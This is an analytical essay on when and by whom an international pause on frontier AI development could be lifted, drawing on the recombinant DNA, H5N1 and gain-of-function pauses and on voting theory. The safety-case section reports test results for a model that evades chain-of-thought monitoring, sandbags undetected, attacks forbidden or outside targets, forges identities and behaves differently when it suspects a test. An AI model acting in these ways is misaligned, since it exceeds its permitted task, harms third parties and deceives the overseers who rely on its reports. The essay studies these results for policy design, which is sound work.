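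The result also depends on which attacks are used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of attacks that hid instructions in material it read. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 3 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used attacks selected from its own competitions and put that chance at 8.5 percent. Someone who wanted the pause lifted would argue for easier attacks and fewer hours of testing, or submit a model that refuses nearly everything, while an opponent could keep a successful attack secret until the week of the decision. Even an honest pass would mostly show that outsiders cannot easily misuse the model, and a model can resist misuse while pursuing aims of its own.

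Interpretability could also be a condition in its own right. Finke imagines requiring a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain through a complete set of intelligible "features", the concepts the network uses in its computation. Research results have been discouraging for this version. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to text with no logical connection to religion. The field gave up on finding one technique that would explain everything, but it has since become more hopeful about a collection of partial ones. Neel Nanda describes a similar change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team now judges its methods by whether they help with testable safety problems in today's models. If the condition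 still required a complete explanation, developers could make the labels so loose that they fitted anything. Opponents could reasonably object to whatever remained unexplained, because a dangerous plan might occupy a very small part of a network.

An absence of incidents is a much easier condition to understand. People would presumably keep using existing AI during a pause, so governments could wait for a period without serious harm. One database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. He notes that anyone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Companies that wanted it lifted could conceal incidents or argue about what counts as one. According to a critic's list that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz repeats in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were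 "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. Finke grades this condition medium for accuracy, which looks generous because he doubts that a period without incidents under the restrictions would show that development without them was safe.

For job loss and international disruption, Finke suggests that each government submit a contingency plan in a set format. It is easy to check that a plan exists but very hard to check that it would work, because the upheaval it prepares for hasn't happened yet. A government that wanted the pause lifted could submit an unfunded plan, and one that wanted the pause to continue could submit nothing. Governments may also file late without any such motive. Only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had filed their emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after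 the deadline. Controls on misuse are easier to judge because governments can see whether they stop criminals from abusing current models, but the same controls may not work on much stronger models.

### Showing that something is safe before it exists

There is also an argument that no condition about the safety of superintelligence could ever be met during a pause:

1. Developers should resume only when they can show that what they will eventually build, superintelligence, is safe.
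2. Evidence about how an AI will behave comes from testing it, from testing similar systems, or from a theory that predicts its behaviour.
3. During a pause nobody may build a superintelligence, so nobody can test one.
4. Weaker systems are not similar enough. A superintelligence might recognise every test and defeat every safeguard, so the good behaviour of a model that could not take over tells us little about one that could.
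5. No existing theory predicts the behaviour of large neural networks well enough to make up for the missing tests, and researchers will not find one without studying stronger systems.
6. Therefore nobody can meet the condition while the pause lasts.

Supporters of a permanent ban can use this argument to conclude that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and opponents of any pause can use it to conclude that a "conditional" pause is a permanent ban under another name. Building a superintelligence to test it would not solve the problem, because the test itself could cause a catastrophe.

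The claim that weaker systems are poor guides has some support from within the industry. When OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, "Progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). The claim about theory is weaker. Nobody has the required theory now, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that decades of work would fail to produce one. The standard in the opening premise may also be higher than a government needs. If a government can stop development again afterwards, it only has to be confident about a slightly more capable model to permit that model.

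The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a related argument against a pause in 2023. Belrose thought that alignment researchers need the feedback they get from trying a method, seeing how the model behaves and correcting it. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose considered fairly well aligned already. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and relied mostly on theory, and Belrose thought they had achieved very little. The methods that made chatbots more obedient also made them more useful, so Belrose doubted that alignment research could flourish while capabilities research was on hold. If this is right, a pause that can be lifted only after progress in alignment would slow that progress.

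Amodei agrees about 2023 but not about the present. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He would use the extra time for alignment, interpretability, testing and "operational excellence", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he is defending a slowdown in which new models keep arriving. He shows that researchers have plenty to do for a year or two, but not that they could finish that work on models that never improve.

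Outside testers had too little time with Astra. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, three days with a near-final version, and Apollo could read the model's reasoning for only two of those days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published its report. With a frozen model, both could keep testing for years. Researchers could also train copies to hide a goal and see whether other teams found it. So Belrose's argument looks much weaker than it did in 2023, at least for the first few years of a pause.

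It would probably become stronger again later. Some problems show up only in more capable models, so researchers cannot practise on them before those models exist. Testing a new way of training also means training new models. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, researchers might be able to keep studying an existing frontier model but could not train another of the same size by a different method. Plan A has an advantage here because its long freeze comes at a much higher level of capability, which gives researchers more capable models to study.

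### A safety case on the evidence of 2026

Another reply to the impossibility argument is that regulators never get proof of safety and do not need it. They could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to make the argument, and critics can attack each part of it. The developer of a powerful AI could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it would not try. The published evidence on Astra gives some idea of how well each argument would work today.

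"The model can't hack well enough to be dangerous" is no longer a good argument for AI safety. Astra was the first model to reach the level OpenAI calls Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The argument from safeguards relies heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. It could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test, without detection. If the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", OpenAI wrote in a passage quoted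 by Transformer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do with little written reasoning. Sandbagging would also undermine a condition based on capability limits, because a model could appear below the limit when it wasn't.

The remaining argument is that the model would not try, and the results on this conflict. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system that the models had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this trap, so the result was some evidence that training against cheating on other tasks had carried over to an unfamiliar one.

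AISI ran a broadly similar test. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked simulated outside targets. Among other things, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented false identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. A regulator who had seen only OpenAI's result might have concluded that Astra respects the limits of its task. Its good behaviour had carried over to OpenAI's test but not reliably to AISI's, though both involved hacking.

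Both results are hard to interpret because Astra often suspects that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra said so in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at the highest setting. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse elsewhere. The suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, Astra may have attacked AISI's outside targets because it realised they were not real. Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less than Sol did, but concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

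Better evidence in Astra's favour comes from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with both models. Astra committed about half as many serious violations, 34 against 73, and the improvement remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. This is probably the most convincing result in the report, since the tasks were real, but it compares two models and does not show that either is safe. Neither model showed behaviour at the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. When an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Here that is about one in 18,000, or up to about 55 such events a day at a million tasks a day, even if the tests perfectly resembled real use. Six days after publishing the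 report, OpenAI revised it to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, according to passages from OpenAI's report quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

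Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to show them. An evaluator at METR, writing in Planned Obsolescence, described a months-long assessment of four companies in which METR had to justify every request in advance and the companies could redact their answers. A friend of the evaluator compared this to auditing a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. The evaluator prefers Plan A's arrangement, in which outside scientists can see nearly all research and rerun experiments, but admits that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

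Without that access, a safety case could become mere paperwork. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping a separate one of its own. He would also like Amodei to make a better safety case for his belief that AI can be built safely, which Amodei gives as a reason not to pause.

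### Small steps up in capability

If developers can't make a safety case for superintelligence, they could make one for a model only slightly more capable than the last. Researchers would study the new model, improve their methods and then ask permission to build the next one. This answers Belrose's objection, because researchers would keep getting new models to study, and developers wouldn't have to show in advance that the final system is safe. The approach relies on each model being similar enough to the previous one for the old evidence to remain useful.

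Similar training compute does not guarantee this. OpenAI cites tests by AISI suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A modest rise in general ability could therefore bring a large loss of oversight. Regulators would do better to judge each step by its effect on their tests. Before allowing the next one, they could have an independent team secretly train some copies of the current model to misbehave and check that the monitors still catch them. The team would have to hide which copies these were from the developer, who could otherwise tune the monitors to pass. Opponents of lifting the pause could make the planted misbehaviour too subtle for any monitor to catch, so there is reason to agree on its difficulty before anyone sees the results.

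## Who judges that the conditions are met

Suppose an independent team plants misbehaviour in copies of a model and reports that the monitors caught 94 percent of it. Someone still has to decide whether 94 percent is enough. If an inspector finds unexplained power use at a data centre, someone has to decide whether the cause is an accounting error or a hidden training run. Most people who know enough to make these decisions also have a stake in the outcome.

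A serious objection to any plan that relies on verification is that people may explain away what the monitoring finds. Plan A's audits and its threat to destroy new chips would discourage open cheating. But when the AI Futures Project imagined how its plan might fail, it included regulators who defer too much to companies, and officials who approve a weak safety case because they want the project to succeed. Better monitoring would do little to prevent these failures, because the monitoring in them already works. It would probably help more to choose judges with different interests and to have them commit in advance to what each test result would mean.

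### A question of fact and a question of value

Whether it is safe to resume depends on how likely a catastrophe is if development resumes, and on how much risk of catastrophe the benefits of resuming would justify. Experts can answer the first question, which is factual, better than other people can, though perhaps not well. They have no special authority on the second, which is about values.

Two officials could accept the same expert estimate of a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to lift the pause. Suppose one thinks lifting it by mistake would be 99 times as bad as continuing it by mistake. That official should lift the pause only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent, so the pause should stay. If the other thinks it would be only 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 5 percent and the pause should end today. No experiment could settle this dispute,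 because it depends on how much weight they give to people who will die of curable diseases during a pause, to people not yet born, and to the fact that most of those at risk never agreed to the risk.

The two questions overlap. Experts have to choose which harms to count, and when data are scarce, someone who dreads a catastrophe may also estimate a higher chance of one. Separating the questions is still useful because a panel of scientists that recommends ending a pause has usually answered both, though its expertise covers only one.

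### Five possible judges

| Judge | What it knows | What it stands to gain | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restricted companies or researchers | The most about their own systems, including unpublished failures | Money and prestige from resuming, or a frozen lead over rivals | Shareholders, funders and courts |
| Independent expert council | The science, but only as much about the models as companies reveal | Grants, jobs and influence, which either side can offer | Whoever appoints it |
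| Government | Intelligence about other countries, and whatever companies must report | Economic growth and military power | Voters or a ruling party |
| Legislature | Testimony from every side, with few experts of its own | Re-election and campaign donations | Voters, who can see how members voted |
| The public | What risks it will tolerate, but little about the technology | Cures and cheaper goods, at the risk of lost jobs or worse | Nobody |

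A company's decision to pause is more credible than its decision to resume. OpenAI lost ground to its rivals by pausing in September 2026, so it presumably had a real reason to do so. But it stood to gain from resuming whether or not the repairs had worked.

A fully independent expert council on AI would be hard to assemble. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, used to, or hope to. Safety researchers have an interest too, because their field attracts money when people are worried about AI. A council could include both groups and disclose their interests, which seems more realistic than looking for experts who have none.

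An elected government can legitimately decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is also competing with other governments over AI. The MIRI draft would leave the final decision to the American and Chinese governments, which have the most to gain from a military lead. A legislature is slower and more open. It is badly suited to judging models one by one, but it could set an acceptable level of risk in law.

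### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists have paused their own research and then had to decide when to resume. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that *E. coli*, the bacterium they used to copy the DNA, might spread genes for antibiotic resistance or genes that cause cancer, because it also lives in the human gut. The eleven signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger. Some of them had pioneered the technique, so they were asking themselves to stop as well.

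The letter gives two versions of the exit condition. Near the beginning, the deferral lasts until scientists have better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. In the last paragraph, it lasts only until people have attempted to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Almost any serious meeting could have satisfied the second version.

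The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers had invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or planning such research, and experts on its hazards. They did not seek official government representatives. Participants voted on disputed passages by a show of hands, and an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with precautions.

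In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers wrote that evaluating the hazards had proved extremely difficult. Without a measurement of the risk, they relied on containment, using four levels of precaution matched to the estimated danger and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. Researchers were still developing some of these bacteria. A few experiments stayed on hold, including those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. The precautions would be strictest at the start, and scientists would revise them as they learned more.

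For most experiments, the pause lasted about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued formal guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter. One biological containment level required bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could amend the guidelines, and it later relaxed them as experience showed that the dangers were minimal, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

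Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but all of them observed it. Some people outside science distrusted the decision to end it. The month the guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, voted for its own moratorium. Congress passed none of the laws its members proposed, and opposition faded as years went by without an accident.

This is the best case for letting researchers judge themselves, but it may have turned out well more because the danger was small than because they judged well. They resumed before they knew it was small. They do deserve credit for resuming in stages and keeping the most dangerous work on hold, which limited the harm they could do if they were wrong.

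### H5N1 influenza, 2012 to 2013

Late in 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, were about to publish ways of making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Both projects had followed recognised American, Dutch and international research frameworks, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The technical reviewers had not settled whether anyone should make such a virus.

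In January 2012, after a public outcry, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) later restated their three aims: to explain the benefits of the work, to describe its safety measures, and to give governments and other organisations time to review their policies. The researchers could meet the first two aims themselves, and the third required only time, so all three could be met without anyone finding that the risk was acceptable.

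The researchers extended the pause, then declared it over on January 23, 2013. They wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The aims had not yet been met in the United States, which was still working on its rules for funding such work. Fouchier said this might take another one to three years and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" (WRVO, *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, 2013). He had other funding and planned to resume within weeks, but Kawaoka depended on American funds and could not. The US government issued its rules 29 days after the pause was declared over.

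Those rules replaced the pause for research that the US health department funded. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) lists seven criteria that a project had to meet, including that the virus could arise through natural evolution and that no safer method could answer the same question. Officials above the funding agency could refuse a project, so the agency no longer decided alone whether to fund it.

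Fouchier defended the decision to resume by saying that 40 of the world's leading influenza experts seemed to think the benefits outweighed the risks. But knowing how a virus spreads gives influenza researchers no special standing to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. These researchers had also defended the value of their work before the pause began.

Many critics did not accept that the pause had achieved its purpose. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, called the decision to end it "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. In an editorial, *Nature*, which had published one of the papers, also regretted the lack of an independent assessment. Tom Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre, asked whether people should be anxious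 if 100 laboratories were doing the work five years later. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota supported the research and trusted both teams, but he thought the year of discussion had not resolved how to share the results safely. An independent assessment would have answered the most common complaint, though it might not have satisfied Inglesby or Osterholm.

### Gain-of-function research, from 2014 to the present

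The US government tried a more independent process the next time. In 2014 its laboratories reported that they had accidentally shipped live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks objectively. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were too unpredictable to assess accurately.

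On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Epstein recounts that the pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy. Officials could satisfy this condition by completing the process, whatever it revealed about the danger.

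During the pause, the National Academies held two symposia, and a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered a risk-benefit analysis. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, then recommended a system of reviews. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the health department adopted a review framework and ended the pause for its own projects after 38 months. No other department did the same, so the pause technically continued for the others.

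This time there was an independent analysis, but the settlement still did not last. In seven years the health department reviewed only four projects under the framework. It approved two with changes, funded the safer parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either these respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research was not being reviewed, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

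Part of the problem was who decided what the rules covered. The NIH used its own definition to conclude that neither the pause nor the later framework applied to a coronavirus project it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It did require the researchers to stop and report back if their modified viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. After the COVID-19 pandemic, Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, of having funded gain-of-function research there. Fauci, who was using a different definition of the term from Paul's, denied it.

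The wording also became looser. Projects had to satisfy eight principles under the White House guidance, but reviewers only had to "consider" them under the health department's framework, so a project may have been able to fail one and still pass. Epstein could not establish whether this affected any decision.

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that now "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk'" (Reason, 2025), though it was an elected president who had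 made the decision on the public's behalf.

The replacement came nearly eleven months late, on July 28, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research but allows them to fund borderline projects once an independent review body has checked that the projects are not prohibited. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the review system exists and agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by January 2027.

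Researchers still make the first judgement. Each must state in writing whether a proposed project might fall under the rules. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative statements, and a false one can make a researcher or institution ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. It makes sense to start with researchers because they know their experiments best, but only if the review body actually does the audits.

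The new policy comes close to separating facts from values, but reviewers will still have to make value judgements. The government has decided that some research is too dangerous to fund, and the review body decides which projects belong in that group. A project counts as dangerous only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote requires reviewers to weigh these against benefits such as new vaccines.

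Critics of gain-of-function research, such as Wain-Hobson (2026) in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed a policy that bars funding for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, which the researchers had declared ready to resume thirteen years earlier. Other scientists, including some who want tighter rules, fear that the policy's vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

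The three pauses ended because people adopted precautions, declared their aims met or completed a process, not because anyone had shown that the risk was below a stated level. Ending a pause this way was good enough for recombinant DNA, where the hazard turned out to be small, but the argument over dangerous viruses has continued for more than a decade. The biologists also depended heavily on public money, so the government could restrain them without passing a law. AI companies raise their own money, so a government that disagreed with their judgement would need stronger powers.

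### How broad is a broad consensus?

The first half of the October 2025 statement's test is a "broad scientific consensus", and whether there is one depends on who is asked. People who do the same work can all agree and still persuade few outsiders. In 2013 all of the influenza researchers who had announced the pause agreed to end it, and the critics came mostly from other fields.

Panels drawn from more fields agree less often. The biosecurity advisory board has places for 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. In December 2011 it advised the journals to remove details from both H5N1 papers. In March 2012 it recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper but by only 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.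 A two-thirds majority gives little assurance that something could not cause a pandemic.

The choice of experts could easily decide the result. A survey might include 1,000 researchers at AI companies and 200 independent safety researchers. If 90 percent of the company researchers and 30 percent of the independent ones think it is safe to resume, 80 percent of the whole sample agrees. If the two groups are weighted equally, support falls to 60 percent. A law that required three-quarters of "AI experts" to agree would end the pause under the first method but not the second.

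Counting votes also hides how worried the minority is. Suppose nine in ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, and the tenth puts it at 20 percent. Ninety percent consider development quite safe, but the average estimate across the whole group is about 2.1 percent, more than twice the cautious official's 1 percent cut-off in the earlier example. The pessimists may be wrong, but unless someone can show why, it would be rash to ignore them just because they are outnumbered.

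American biology policy contains a rough version of a consensus test. Under the 2026 rules, research "has the potential" for a harmful result if people with relevant expertise would generally expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood". The rules don't specify how many experts would have to expect it or what likelihood counts as non-trivial. The test may work for a reviewer who is looking at one experiment and can ask for changes, but it would be a weak basis for lifting a worldwide restriction.

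A better test would fix the list of experts when the pause began, before anyone knew how they would answer. Each expert would give a probability about a particular step in capability over a particular period, and the answers would be published with each expert's financial interests. The test could also require a majority within each group, so that company researchers could not outvote everyone else. Since the biosecurity board changed its advice within a few months, it would be wise to ask the experts twice, perhaps a year apart.

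Finke expects experts' views to converge as the risks become more apparent, and thinks conversations between American and Chinese researchers would speed this up. He may be right, but a successful pause would prevent some of the events that might have changed people's minds.

### What polls measure

The second half of the statement's test is "strong public buy-in". In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

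A question's wording affects some answers more than others. When Pew asked a similar question in February and offered "not sure" as an answer, 16 percent chose it. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent still said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as in October. Only 19 percent said the pace was about right, and 2 percent said it was too slow. The polls were eight months apart, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people who dislike the pace are fairly sure of their view and that those who seem content with it are less sure.

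None of these people answered the question that would matter at the end of a pause. Those who said "too fast" might want a total halt or only slightly slower product releases. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Many people therefore seem to want AI to slow down and the United States to stay ahead. If China appeared to be catching up during a pause, they might demand an end to it even though AI had become no safer.

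In the October survey, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under control. Their values could reasonably lead them to oppose a superintelligence even if scientists considered it perfectly controllable. A government that continued the pause for that reason would need to explain that the pause had a new purpose.

A poll could measure the public's tolerance for risk more directly. Pollsters could give each respondent a randomly chosen figure for the chance of a catastrophe, attribute it to independent experts, and ask whether development should resume. The results would show roughly the level of risk at which majority support disappears. People tend to have trouble telling very small probabilities apart, so their answers might be much the same for 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. A panel of ordinary citizens who spent several weeks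 hearing evidence could do better, though its result would depend more on who was chosen, because it would have fewer members.

Familiarity with AI may help less than one might hope. Katherine Ognyanova and her colleagues surveyed 5,154 Americans in the summer of 2026 and found that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, Rutgers, 2026).

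The public would also have to believe whoever gave it the experts' estimate. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI, so almost any single judge would start without the support of most voters. In a December 2025 poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

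These polls cover only the United States, so if "the public" means humanity, nobody yet knows what it thinks. Finke notes that most countries have little data on whether people want to limit AI, and in China a survey might reveal more about what people feel free to say than what they think.

### Dividing the judgement

No judge is both well informed and disinterested, so it makes sense to divide the work. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk when it imposed the pause, before anyone knew which companies would gain from a particular level. An expert council with members from rival groups could then estimate the risk and publish its disagreements. The government would make the final decision and would have to explain publicly why if it departed from the estimate.

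The estimate is the weak point, because a legislature might accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, but experts judging an unfamiliar kind of AI could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The council could then reach almost any decision by choosing how to combine its members' estimates. In the earlier example, the median estimate is 0.1 percent, which would end the pause, and the average is about 2.1 percent, which would continue it. The legislature would therefore need to specify how to combine the estimates as well as how much risk to accept. That choice of method is a value judgement about how much weight to give the most worried experts, and the legislature should make it openly.

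An international pause would need more than one council, because the United States and China would probably each insist on their own. If the American experts put the risk at half a percent and the Chinese experts put it at 5 percent, neither council could overrule the other. The result would then depend on whether one government could end the pause without the other's consent.

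## Requiring every party to agree before a pause ends

Under a unanimity rule, every party with a vote could veto ending the pause, so the pause would continue if American and Chinese experts disagreed about the risk of resuming. The MIRI draft would at first limit the vetoes to two countries. Finke warns that if every signatory has a veto, a pause may continue after people have dealt with the risks.

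### One optimist is enough

A mistaken decision to end a pause could harm the countries that opposed it as badly as those that voted for it. An AI that escaped from a data centre in one country could reach computers in all the others within minutes. Each country therefore has a good reason to want a veto. There is also a statistical reason for a veto, which applies even if every government acts in good faith.

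Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for the group, but each estimates the action's value with a random error that averages zero. A harmful action goes ahead if even one member's error is large enough to make it look good. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero, a single decision-maker has a 16 percent chance of thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one member thinks so is about 50 percent in a group of four and 82 percent in a group of ten.

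They give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but one person who thought the risk was small was enough to cause a plague of rabbits across the country.

A unanimity rule lets the most pessimistic government decide for everyone, whereas the most optimistic one would decide if each government judged separately whether AI development had become safe. Bostrom and colleagues treat these as the same error in opposite directions. They illustrate the unanimity case with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but he has to stay because one giantess refuses.

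The curse is a reason not to let any one party lift the pause, but it doesn't justify giving every party a veto over lifting it. In the model, a simple majority vote does almost as well as perfect knowledge, because the median member's error is usually small. A stricter rule is justified only if lifting the pause by mistake would be much worse than continuing it by mistake. This is plausible for superintelligence, because governments that wrongly continue a pause can vote again the next year, while wrongly lifting it could lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone.

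### The price of consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh the drawbacks of stricter and looser voting rules in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book. As a rule requires more votes, the harm a person can suffer from being outvoted falls, reaching zero at unanimity. But the time and effort needed to reach a decision rise, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule is the one that minimizes the total of the two. They add in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

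The second cost rises so steeply because of bargaining. If a decision needs only eight votes out of ten, a member who demands too much gets nothing because the others can turn to someone else, but they can't do that if it needs all ten. Each member then has what Buchanan and Tullock call a "monopoly of an essential resource", their consent, and the most stubborn members get the best terms. *The Costs of Decision-Making* mentions towns where owners of 20 percent of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. It is much easier to win over the other 80 percent than to win over everyone.

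Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on something close to unanimity where a decision could do them severe harm, and developing superintelligence seems to be such a decision. But when they say that unanimity fully protects people from being harmed by a vote they lose, they have in mind a group that has not yet acted. Countries in a pause already have, and each goes without new medicines and economic growth for as long as another country's veto lasts. Rae (1975) criticised the whole ideal of government by consent along these lines, arguing that people cannot escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. A unanimity rule prevents a majority from exposing a country to a danger it has not accepted, but it also lets one country keep all the others in the pause.

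A government can also use its veto to get something unrelated. In 2023 Russia privately threatened to block the renewal of UN sanctions on the Somali insurgents Al-Shabaab unless Britain deleted a brief reference to Eritrea, according to Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*. Similar wording had appeared every year since 2009 without strong Russian objections. Since then, Eritrea had begun voting with Russia at the UN on the war in Ukraine. A government that cared little about AI could ask for chips, lower tariffs or a favourable border settlement in return for its vote to end the pause. A country using the pause to catch up with the leaders might refuse any offer.

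Lifting the pause in small steps would help somewhat. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people bargain less hard when a big decision becomes a series of small ones, because there is less to win each time. A veto over a slight rise in the compute limit is worth much less than a veto over the whole pause, though a holdout would have more chances to use it.

### A worked example

Suppose each party votes independently, and votes to lift the pause with probability 0.9 if lifting it is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. The chance that a motion to lift passes then depends on the voting rule as follows.

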